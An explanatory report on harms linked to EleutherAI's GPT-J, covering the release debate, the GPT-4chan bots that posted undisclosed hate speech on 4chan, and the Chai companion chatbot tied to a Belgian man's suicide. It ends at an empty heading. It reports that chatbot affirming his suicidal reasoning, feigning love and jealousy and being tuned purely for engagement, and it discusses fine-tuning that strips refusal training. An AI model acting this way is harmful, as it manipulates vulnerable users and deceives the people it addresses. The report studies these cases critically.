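# Misuse and harms involving EleutherAI's language models: GPT-4chan, the Chai chatbot and WormGPT

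## GPT-J and EleutherAI's argument for releasing it

GPT-J is a language model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021 for anyone to download, run and alter. It has six billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine what text the model produces. Parameters are also called weights, so a model whose developer publishes them is called "open-weight". Three controversies followed. In 2022 a YouTuber trained GPT-J on posts from the forum 4chan and let the resulting bot post there. In 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after weeks of talking to a chatbot on the Chai app, and a few months later a seller offered criminals a chatbot named WormGPT. Reports linked the Chai chatbot and WormGPT to GPT-J.

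EleutherAI began in July 2020 to build a public copy of GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had just described but not released, according to *EleutherAI*, a history written by members of the group (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They worked unpaid on a Discord chat server that anyone could join, and the group had no formal membership. It later became a non-profit in the United States.

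Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki built GPT-J. InfoQ (2021) reported that training took about five weeks on Google's specialised chips, and Google donated the computing time. In his newsletter *Import AI 253*, Jack Clark (2021), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, found it "quite mysterious" that Google supported such projects while hardly acknowledging its support. By the time Clark wrote, on 14 June 2021, people could download the model or try it on a web page. The files reached Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, in August (EleutherAI, *gpt-j-6b*, 2021). EleutherAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the software for any purpose.

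GPT-J performed well for its size but fell well short of the best models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it got 69.7% right. OpenAI reported 70.3% for a version of GPT-3 of similar size and 76.2% for the full GPT-3, which was almost thirty times larger. EleutherAI's previous model, GPT-Neo, scored 62.2%.

GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a collection of text that EleutherAI had assembled to train language models. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, describe 825 gibibytes of mostly English text from 22 sources, including web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code, court opinions and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They excluded a few datasets, but their general policy was to document troubling content and leave it in, because what counts as suitable depends on the use. They also argued that people can read a racist text without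 adopting its views and that a good model should be able to do the same, so trying to prevent bad output "from the training set side is unproductive". They conceded that no one yet knew how to build such a model.

### What a base model does, and what fine-tuning changes

GPT-J is a base model, meaning that its developers trained it only to predict text. The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage of up to 2,048 tokens, the model computes the probability that each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating this step to produce sentences and pages.

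Training uses the same prediction. The procedure takes a real passage, hides what comes next, and scores the model by

loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens).

The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. GPT-J trained on 402 billion tokens this way.

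Nothing in that process encourages honesty, courtesy or refusal. If a prompt looks like a forum quarrel, the model will tend to continue the quarrel, because such documents usually continue that way. EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, the model card that accompanies the files, warns that the model may produce offensive text without notice, that it is unfit for "human-facing interactions" as it stands, and that nobody should deploy it without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation. Some of this wording is later than the release. The card contrasts GPT-J with ChatGPT, which did not exist until November 2022, and EleutherAI's file history records an edit to the section on use on 29 March 2023, a day after a Belgian newspaper reported the death of the Chai user. The history gives no reason for the edit.

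Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model from its published parameters on a smaller, chosen body of text. The loss function stays the same and only the text changes, so the model's predictions move towards the style and content of the new text. In 2023 Databricks, a data company, used this for a harmless purpose, fine-tuning GPT-J on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. Willison (2023), in *24th March 2023*, observed that a raw model that had been extremely hard to interact with came to feel much more like ChatGPT. The same procedure works when the training text is hate speech or fraudulent emails.

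Fine-tuning also takes little computing power. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models slightly larger than GPT-J on 305 million tokens in about 17 hours, using two Nvidia H200 chips. This would have taken longer in 2021, when every chip on sale was far slower. But 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text used to train GPT-J originally, and changing a model's tone can often be done with less.

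### Why a developer cannot take a model back

A company that keeps its model on its own servers sees each request and can filter answers or close an account. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains why publishing the weights gives up all of these controls. A developer can ask a hosting site to remove the files, but people who have already downloaded them can keep their copies and pass them on. The developer also can't see what users do, because they run the model on their own computers or on rented ones. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-J takes up about 12 gigabytes, so it fits on a single high-end graphics card.

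A stricter licence would have made a limited difference. BigScience, another open research project of the period, released its models under terms that took possible harms into account. Such terms give a developer grounds to complain if an identifiable company breaks them, but Kapoor and colleagues note that they are hard to enforce and that malicious users can ignore them.

### The argument of 2021

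EleutherAI knew that the decision to release a model was irreversible, and it gave three reasons for the decision in a post entitled *Why Release a Large Language Model?* The post was about the group's plan for a GPT-3-like model in general, and Clark linked to it when he covered GPT-J. He did not accept every argument but was glad that EleutherAI had made them public.

EleutherAI argued that releasing GPT-J would help safety research. Its members thought that a scaled-up version of existing language models might one day become dangerously powerful, and they wanted people to study such models before that happened. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model produces its output, requires access to the weights, and some abilities appear only in large models. Researchers without a rich employer therefore needed a large model whose weights they could access. The group considered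 the risk small at this scale because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed. EleutherAI said it would not have released a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might be capable of.

EleutherAI also claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 "was done the moment the paper was published". OpenAI's paper had shown that a simple design worked if made large enough, so any well-funded organisation could then copy it. If volunteers with donated computing time could do so, EleutherAI argued, "just about anyone can". The group expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause over 99% of the damage, and it considered any attempt to keep the technology from them futile. It therefore favoured letting everyone else study and use it.

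EleutherAI's last argument was that troll farms and social media recommendation systems already flooded public debate with propaganda cheaply. Language models might do the same, but withholding one tool would leave the underlying weakness in place, and EleutherAI compared doing so to security theatre. It called language models a "Photoshop for text", arguing that society had adapted to doctored photographs without banning the software.

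The research argument has held up best. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the paper on EleutherAI's next and larger model, cites a series of studies on the memorisation, ethics and inner workings of language models that earlier public releases had made possible. The argument about damage is weaker. EleutherAI offered no data for either of its 99% figures, which are best read as guesses. EleutherAI also assumed that well-funded actors were the dangerous ones. States and large companies could train their own models, but it does not follow that they account for nearly all the harm, particularly when the harm is harassment, fraud or a badly supervised product.

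### Who gains from a release, and marginal risk

The main objection to release is that it also helps people who could never have trained such a model. Kapoor and colleagues cite Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, among those who fear that public weights make malicious actors more effective. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 series, which Meta released in 2023, would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. Someone who downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only for fine-tuning, which is much cheaper.

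In 2022, Black and colleagues at EleutherAI answered part of this objection by arguing that companies and governments with the money to train language models were "overwhelmingly more likely to do large scale harm" than a random individual. They also argued for release on the grounds that it would mainly benefit people with less funding and infrastructure. But those people include fraudsters and pranksters, and the comparison with companies and governments covers only large-scale harm. Black and colleagues wrote that their case depended on the circumstances of that particular release.

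How much a given release adds is an empirical matter, and the usual term for it is marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues define this as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. (Two of the co-authors, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, worked at EleutherAI.) An assessment in their framework has six steps:

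1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist. An email filter, for instance, may stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could absorb the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

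They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary assessment, they judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent.

For GPT-J, the answer depends on the date and on which models it is compared with. In mid-2021 the alternatives were smaller open models, which wrote noticeably worse, and GPT-3, which was available only through OpenAI's own interface. By March 2023 Willison was calling GPT-J "a much older model", and people who wanted to fine-tune a model had better options. The definition also covers only intentional misuse, so it can miss a company that carelessly deploys a companion chatbot without intending harm.

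A low marginal risk does not settle whether a release is wise. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework neither weighs benefits against risks nor covers unforeseen dangers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that if each release need only be slightly riskier than the last, the total risk can become unacceptable unless someone has set a tolerable level beforehand. EleutherAI's refusal to publish a model of unprecedented size was a rough version of such a limit. The idea of a limit still has support at companies that keep their own models closed. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American firms from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), opposed such bans in *Our position on open-weights models* and called open models a public good so long as they lack dangerous capabilities.

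### From openness to filtered training data

The emphasis of EleutherAI's public position shifted after 2021. Phang and colleagues listed "not everything should be public" among the drawbacks of their method. They explained that the group weighed its major releases carefully but could not vet all the discussion on an open server, so it relied on community norms. In late 2023 Stella Biderman, the group's executive director, addressed the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and AI experts. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she told the senators that acceptable use depends on a context that a model's developer cannot know in advance, so the developer should publish full information about the model's abilities, limits and biases to help whoever deploys it judge what is appropriate. She also challenged the assumption that closed models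 are the safe alternative, saying that their filters are better at making models look safe than at making them safe, and that users can easily get around them.

If Biderman is right about the filters, open models add less risk than they seem to, because closed models are less safe than they seem. Her account of responsibility relies on deployers meaning well and reading the documentation, so it does little to stop one who wants the harmful output.

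*Deep Ignorance*, which EleutherAI published with the UK AI Security Institute in August 2025, addresses that harder case. Developers usually make a model safe after its main training by teaching it to refuse, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can undo this. Working from Biderman's original idea, O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a model would resist such fine-tuning better if the dangerous material had been left out of its main training. They tested this with biology that could be used in weapons, and measured the model's knowledge of it with related but harmless questions.

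They filtered the training text in two stages. First, they flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and passed without further review. They then used a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, to decide which flagged documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power of the whole training run. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the main training text.

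The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and much worse on the biology questions. They scored no better than chance on the harder question format, which does not show the model the alternative answers. The team then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this, more than ten times as many as models with the best existing safeguards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon weakened the leading rival method, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

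O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they tested small models without chat training, that their multiple-choice questions are only a proxy for real danger, and that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist. 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many in absolute terms, and an attacker could easily run a few thousand more; they expect good training data to be harder to get. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt. Adding the rival method helped with this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and pasted information together.

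Filtering appears to work for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small share of documents, but it does not work reliably for tendencies such as abusive language or a readiness to go along with harmful requests. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data sometimes ended up with models that were easier to manipulate. The 2025 results conflict less with the Pile paper's dismissal of filtering than they might seem to, because Gao and colleagues were writing about hateful content, not weapons. Insulting people on 4chan, acting as a companion and writing plausible fraudulent emails require no rare technical facts, so a GPT-J trained on text filtered in this way would probably have served all three purposes about as well.

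## GPT-4chan: a model trained on 4chan posts and released on the same forum

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning research on YouTube, published a video about a language model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from the forum 4chan, then let bots running the model post there for days without telling the forum's users. He also published the weights. Few people objected to the training itself. Critics most strongly condemned his use of the bots, and people disagreed about whether he should have published the weights.

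### The posts and the model

4chan users can post without an account, and almost all of them stay anonymous. They start a thread with a picture and a message, and others reply with text, a picture or both. The site deletes threads about a week after they become inactive. Its "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/, has very little moderation, and many of its users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages.

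Old threads disappear, which made the board hard to study. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) released a free dataset of 134.5 million posts, without their images, from about 3.4 million threads written between June 2016 and November 2019. Their software checked the list of active threads every five minutes and copied each thread once it closed. They hoped others would use the text to train hate-speech detectors and to trace how material spreads from 4chan to other sites.

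Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on this dataset for one epoch, a single pass through the text. According to The Next Web, he also built in the thread structure so that the model could reply like a regular user of the board. Kilcher called the model good "in a terrible sense" and said it could discuss events that happened long after the last post in the dataset, presumably because the thread it was replying to mentioned them.

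In the model card, *GPT-4chan*, Kilcher suggested that researchers could use the model to study such forums or to detect toxic text. The detection method compares how probable a passage is under the two models, for example by computing

score = log p(text | GPT-4chan) − log p(text | GPT-J).

A high score means the passage is more typical of /pol/ than of the general text GPT-J was trained on. Kilcher reported promising first results in the model card. Kilcher, who had already deployed the model himself, also warned in the card that it would very likely produce hate speech and strongly advised against deploying it without strict limits.

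### The bots on /pol/

/pol/ shows the flag of the country each post came from, and 4chan blocks many of the services that disguise a user's location. Kilcher got around this block and made his first bot appear to post from the Seychelles, according to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*. Input reported that the bot made about 1,500 posts in the first 24 hours, or roughly one a minute.

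For the next 24 hours Kilcher ran nine more bots alongside it. Together they made over 15,000 posts, which he estimated was more than 10% of the board's posts that day. That is plausible, since The Next Web gives the board's usual traffic as about 150,000 posts a day, and Papasavva and colleagues counted an average of 112,300 between 2016 and 2019. He then switched the bots off, adjusted them and ran them for another day. In total, they made more than 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads. All the counts of bot posts come from Kilcher, who logged the bots' exchanges and offered the logs to researchers.

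Users first noticed how often someone from the Seychelles was posting. Some suspected a bot, others a government agent or a whole team, and one thought the poster was real because it had mentioned a wife. The best clue was its many blank replies. Real users leave the text blank when they post only a picture, and the bot copied the blank text but could not add a picture. Mellor (2022) reported in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that this mistake gave it away. After about two days, many users had worked out that it was a bot, but by Kilcher's account most of them missed the other nine. They went on accusing one another of being bots after he had stopped running his.

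Passing as human on /pol/ is not hard, because posts there are short and often incoherent. In *This is the worst AI ever*, the Reddit thread where Kilcher announced the model, one user recalled a chat-room bot that used no machine learning. It picked a rare word from someone's message and replied with an old message containing the same word. The user said dozens of people took it for a real person.

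### Hugging Face's decisions

Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, recounts in *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy* (2022) that Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before publishing the weights there. The company had not finished building gated access, which makes users request permission or accept terms before downloading. One of its employees later wrote that the company probably should have asked Kilcher to wait.

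Hugging Face at first kept the model up after "a lot of internal debate", its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained in *Decision to Post*, a discussion that Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, had opened on the model's page. The company set two conditions. The model's card and video had to warn clearly about its problems, and the demo that let visitors try a model in their browser had to be disabled. Delangue called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate", but he thought researchers could learn from the model, partly because text from places like 4chan is already in the training data of other models.

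Disabling the demo made little difference. It may have been on at first, since Kurenkov describes it as part of the original release, and anyone could also try the model on Kilcher's own website. Cramer tried a demo four times with harmless text and got offensive replies three times. One was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. She guessed from this that about 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic, but four trials are too few to support a figure. Another participant argued that the demo was a minor risk compared with the weights, which would let someone generate and post messages automatically, as Kilcher had done.

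On 7 June Hugging Face rushed out its gating tool and applied it to GPT-4chan. It soon blocked all downloads, leaving only the page and the model card. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. One of them had put a copy on the Internet Archive, and others were sharing it by torrent. Kilcher said he had nothing to do with the copies, but he added checksums to the card so people could verify that a copy matched the original.

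### The argument about harm

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge or consent, on a forum that she said was full of teenagers and known for radicalising its users. She wrote that no ethics board would have approved the experiment. She saw nothing wrong with training a model on 4chan posts and testing it. She proposed sharing the weights through the system that medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement before they get access.

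Kilcher replied by asking for "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that came from access to GPT-4chan and could not have been caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. In Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), he called the project "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He said he was a YouTuber, not an academic, that his bots' posts were milder than most on 4chan, and that he had limited their posting and kept the bot code to himself. Some people on Twitter defended the project as a way to raise awareness of what language models could do, and most of the replies on Reddit were amused.

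Kilcher demanded proof that harm had occurred and that other tools could not have caused it. His critics rejected the first demand. Kurenkov compared it to publishing a malware kit and declaring it harmless a few days later because nobody had yet reported an attack. The researcher Anna Rogers argued that damage to mental health accumulates, as with passive smoking. If so, no single post could provide the proof of harm Kilcher wanted.

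The second demand is a version of the marginal-risk test, and Kilcher had a better case here. Kurenkov accepted that someone could build a similar bot from GPT-J or GPT-2, and that the dataset was free to download. But GPT-4chan came ready to produce abuse, and Kilcher had published code for running it on a server. Together, these spared users work that many could not have done themselves. Kilcher conceded that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant. He also told Vice that the model was hard to aim at a particular target. That would limit its use against individuals, but it could still be used to flood a forum.

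No harassment campaign using the downloaded copies seems to have come to light. The best-documented harm was to Oakden-Rayner, who received transphobic and other hateful messages after criticising Kilcher. Kilcher condemned the messages, which came from people rather than the model.

Kilcher's defence is awkward for EleutherAI, because if GPT-4chan added nothing that GPT-J couldn't already do, GPT-J was the more important release. Cramer argued that OpenAI would have banned Kilcher for trying this with GPT-3, and that he used GPT-J to avoid a ban. But GPT-2 was already public, and a Reddit user mentioned having fine-tuned GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's earlier model, on another 4chan board about a year before. GPT-J probably made the posts more convincing, but someone could have run a cruder version of the prank without it.

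### Who was to blame

On 21 June two Stanford professors, the computer scientist Percy Liang and the political scientist Rob Reich, published a statement and invited others in the field to sign it. By 5 July it had 360 signatories, including Kurenkov, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and two of the researchers who had compiled the /pol/ dataset. Liang and Reich (2022) called the deployment "a clear example of irresponsible practice" because Kilcher had posted tens of thousands of hateful messages without disclosing that a bot wrote them. They accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for instance to detect it. They did not ask for limits on the weights or mention GPT-J or EleutherAI.

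Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, describes Liang and Reich's statement as a censure of the model's release, which goes further than what they wrote. She asks who else might share the blame, including 4chan's posters, the dataset's compilers, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Liang and Reich had appealed to the norms of "the AI community", but Vee doubts that such a community exists. Most of the signatories worked at universities or technology companies, whereas Kilcher had made the model on his own with free resources, so no ethics board had authority over him.

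EleutherAI seems to have made no public statement about GPT-4chan. Its 2021 argument about well-funded organisations does not fit Kilcher's case, because he did not need such funding.

### The claim that the model was "more truthful"

Kilcher announced in his video that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". He was relying on the test in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and politics, that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. A model that has learned to imitate human text may repeat the misconception. In the paper's trials, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst, so beating GPT-3 on this test was not a great achievement.

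Kilcher's headline result came from the multiple-choice version. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a later post by the test's designers, explains the scoring. Each question has one correct answer and typically four or five wrong ones, and the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. GPT-4chan chose correctly 22.5% of the time. Random guessing would score 22.6%, above one in five because some questions have fewer options. GPT-J and GPT-3 scored lower than GPT-4chan.

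A model can score below chance only if something draws it towards wrong answers, and this test contains many popular ones. Such a model can improve by becoming more erratic. If fine-tuning makes a share r of its choices random and leaves the rest as they were, its expected score becomes

(1 − r) × old score + r × chance score.

If a model that scores 15% made half of its choices at random, its score would rise to 18.8% without adding any knowledge. Kurenkov thought that something like this had probably happened, and that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would have worked even better. He did not check the individual answers to confirm this, but a score that guessing can match is not evidence of truthfulness.

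GPT-4chan also beat GPT-J when the models had to write their own answers. But Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a refusal or a true but irrelevant remark counts. Kurenkov suggested that GPT-4chan may have scored higher by giving off-topic answers. Another language model graded the answers, and it had probably been trained on little text like GPT-4chan's, so it may have misjudged some of them.

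It is unclear how seriously Kilcher meant the claim. On 5 June he wrote on Twitter that his model was more truthful than GPT-3 by standard benchmarks, and he told Vice that his results had "exposed weaknesses in current benchmarks". Kurenkov had not seen him make the second argument anywhere. Vee accepts it as a real contribution to research. It is more defensible than the first, though Kilcher could have made it without publishing the weights. The test's designers have since produced a version with only two options per question. When they compared it with the old one, they considered whether models had been getting answers right by picking the odd one out.

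### Later research on 4chan text

Other researchers have since used the same /pol/ dataset for the kind of work its compilers intended. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite 100,000 pairs of posts and replies in order to remove the abuse while keeping any useful knowledge of the world.

Developers more often filter toxic text out of training data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) tested this on the Pile, the dataset used to train GPT-J. Removing about the most toxic 9% of the text lowered the resulting model's score on a combined measure of toxic output by about 18%, but also made the model about 1% worse at recognising toxic text.

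Li, Chen and colleagues argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that removing text like 4chan posts from training data can be a mistake. They trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding /pol/ posts in proportions from 0% to 25%. As expected, the posts made the models more toxic before any correction. On prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minorities and other groups, average toxicity rose from 41 out of 100 for the clean model to 50 for the model with 10% 4chan text.

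They then applied steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. Weak steering reduced toxicity to 36 in the clean model and 16 in the 10% model. Strong steering reduced it to 20 and 3, but made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 10% model. The benefit was smaller when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

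Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model which has seen little toxic text represents toxicity poorly and mixes it up with other concepts. Pushing against toxicity then disturbs those concepts too. They measure this mixing as

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where v is the direction of a concept, as a vector of length one. A value near zero means that steering can change one concept and leave the others alone. In a very small test model, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as they added more examples of it. In the larger models, simple classifiers reading the internal activity recognised toxic text better after training on 4chan posts.

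These findings do not vindicate GPT-4chan. Li and colleagues mixed a minority of 4chan text into a model's original training data and then corrected the resulting model, whereas Kilcher fine-tuned an already trained model only on 4chan text and did not correct it. The study's evidence also comes from small models, with two training runs for each mixture. Steering happens while the model is running, so anyone who downloads the weights of a model trained on such a mixture can leave it out and get a more toxic model than one trained on clean text.

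## The Chai chatbot and the death of a Belgian user

On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. He talked to Eliza on Chai, an app made by a small company in Palo Alto, California. The app's chatbots ran on a modified version of EleutherAI's GPT-J. People still disagree about how much the chatbot contributed to his death and whether EleutherAI shares any responsibility for it.

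### What La Libre reported

The man's widow spoke to La Libre anonymously, and *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) calls the couple Pierre and Claire. They had two young children, and Pierre was a health researcher. About two years before his death, he became preoccupied with climate change. He read about it constantly, withdrew from his family and became very religious. Eventually he saw no human solution to climate change and placed his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence.

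Claire knew he was talking to a chatbot but paid little attention at first. She read the conversations only after his death, when she found them on his computer and phone. La Libre, which also read them, found that the chatbot went along with his reasoning almost every time and never contradicted him. When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, it replied that they were dead. It also imitated love and jealousy, with lines such as "I feel that you love me more than her". He came to treat it as a person, and he raised the idea of sacrificing himself if the chatbot would look after the planet and save humanity. In their last exchange he said he still wanted to join it, and the chatbot did not try to dissuade him.

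Some early reports named the wrong product. La Libre's opening lines referred to ChatGPT technology, and the headline of The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) named OpenAI's chatbot. The Brussels Times corrected its article the next day to say that the chatbot used GPT-J. La Libre had correctly named GPT-J in an interview published alongside its main story (Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*). The mistake mattered because Chai's chatbot freely presented itself as having feelings, which OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to do, according to Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023).

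### The evidence on cause

Claire is convinced that her husband would still be alive if he had never talked to Eliza. A psychiatrist he saw occasionally agrees. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, concluded from the conversations that an extremely strong emotional dependence had led to the suicide. These opinions deserve weight, particularly those of the two people who knew him, but all three were formed after his death.

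Pierre had also been struggling before he found the chatbot. About a year earlier, Claire was worried enough to urge him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) mentions a history of psychological difficulties. The last conversation also refers to earlier suicidal acts or intentions. This evidence is hard to interpret because Pierre connected those acts or intentions with the chatbot. He said that he had been thinking of it and had once taken a Bible verse as a sign from it. He may already have been at serious risk, and the chatbot may then have become part of how he thought about dying.

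Other journalists could not check the story. Tim Verheyden of the Flemish broadcaster VRT writes in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023) that VRT and the magazine Knack had known of the case for weeks. VRT asked the family's intermediary whether the man had a history of psychological problems, had experienced psychosis or was taking medication that might affect his behaviour. The intermediary dismissed these questions as intrusive and sensational. La Libre printed only a very small part of six weeks of conversation, and Verheyden thought the extract showed at most that the chatbot had not stopped him.

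That slightly understates the extract, in which the chatbot goes beyond failing to help and asks Pierre why he had not acted sooner. But the extract can't show what Pierre would have done without the chatbot, and no one has published the medical information that might help to answer that. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the chatbot reinforced the beliefs of a man in crisis and did nothing to interrupt them when he talked about suicide.

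### Fiction and a score for engagement

Chai described its methods in a paper published the same month. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wrote that being engaging and entertaining is the critical quality to optimise in a social chatbot. They used a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Fiction produced more captivating replies than ordinary conversation data, which had produced bland ones.

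The model's training on fiction may explain replies that puzzled Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert at Vlerick Business School who read the conversations and put the family in touch with La Libre. She told Lovens that replies such as "Oh, God no…" made her suspect that a person was amusing himself at Pierre's expense. She then learned that the people who created individual chatbots on the platform could not type replies live, though they could add samples of human dialogue. A model trained on novels can produce such exclamations without human help. Jealous lovers and promises of eternal union are also common in novels, and training a model to continue stories does not teach it to break off a scene in which a man offers to sacrifice himself.

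The chatbot's character may also have played a part. Chai's users could create their own chatbots by writing an opening message, some facts for the chatbot to remember and a prompt. Vice found several user-made chatbots named Eliza alongside the app's default one, and the press reports do not establish which one Pierre used.

Chai then added a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers built it from GPT-2, a much smaller and older model than GPT-J. Given the recent conversation and a proposed reply, it estimates

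R(reply) = P(engaging | reply, conversation so far).

Training it required millions of replies labelled as engaging or not. Paying people to label them would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers took the labels from users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counts as engaging if the user went on to send at least K more messages. In a conversation with L replies, the label of reply number i is

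yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ L − K, and yᵢ = 0 otherwise.

If K is 2 and a user leaves after ten replies, the first eight replies get the label 1 because the user sent at least two messages after each of them. The ninth and tenth get 0. The labels don't depend on the wording of the replies or on the user's reason for staying or leaving.

Chai used the finished reward model for best-of-N selection, which means generating N candidate replies and showing the user only the highest-scoring one. Chai set N at 4, so if the candidates scored 0.58, 0.64, 0.81 and 0.70, the user would see the third. Raising N to 16 lengthened conversations by about a further 14%, but it also multiplied the computation required and would have delayed replies. In a separate test, each added second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

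This objective has no term for safety. A reply that keeps a desperate person typing gets the same label as a good joke, while one that persuades them to close the app and ring a helpline gets a 0. The reward model also can't detect a decline over several weeks, because the researchers chose to give it only the last 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Outside the reward model, Chai had a filter for sexual content, which users could switch off. But when De Standaard tested the app before La Libre's story appeared, conversations about suicide triggered no warning.

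The reward model may have chosen the replies Pierre read, but nobody has shown that it did. In the paper's experiments, some users got the reward model and others did not, and Claire did not disclose the date of Pierre's death. Chai's founders also told Vice that they had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes the chatbot's own parameters. The paper describes best-of-N selection, which does not change them, as a first step towards that method.

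### What the live tests measured

The researchers tested the reward model by comparing Chai users who got it with users who got the same chatbot without it. When they trained it on 12 million labelled replies, the average conversation became about 51% longer. Training it on the same amount of data to predict whether users would press the button for a different reply lengthened conversations by 21%.

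In a separate test, they followed new users for thirty days and compared three targets for the reward model. The changes in the table are relative to having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

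The last column shows relative changes, each uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points. If 10 of every 100 users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30.3% increase would raise that number to about 13. The target that lengthened conversations most had the worst user retention of the three, so a company that wants both has reason to combine targets, as Chai did in its best-performing version.

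The paper reads like an unfinished draft. Some results are still marked "X%", and the abstract mentions conversations up to 70% longer, which is more than any figure in the results tables. But the experiments were large, and the main effects are far bigger than their margins of error, so they are good evidence that the method kept people talking and brought them back. The researchers did not measure how it affected users' wellbeing.

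The averages also leave out the heaviest users. On 25 October 2022 Chai recorded 531,044 conversations. Half lasted ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% (about 6,400) ran to more than 500 messages and 0.1% (about 530) to more than 5,000. A few very long conversations can skew an average, so the researchers counted only those of up to 100 messages. This was statistically sensible, but it excluded the people most likely to have become dependent on a chatbot.

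Chai also had a financial interest in long conversations. The app allowed 70 free messages a day and, according to De Standaard, constantly pushed users to subscribe for 14 euros a month. The researchers describe retention as the measure companies often aim to improve.

### The warning and the journalists' tests

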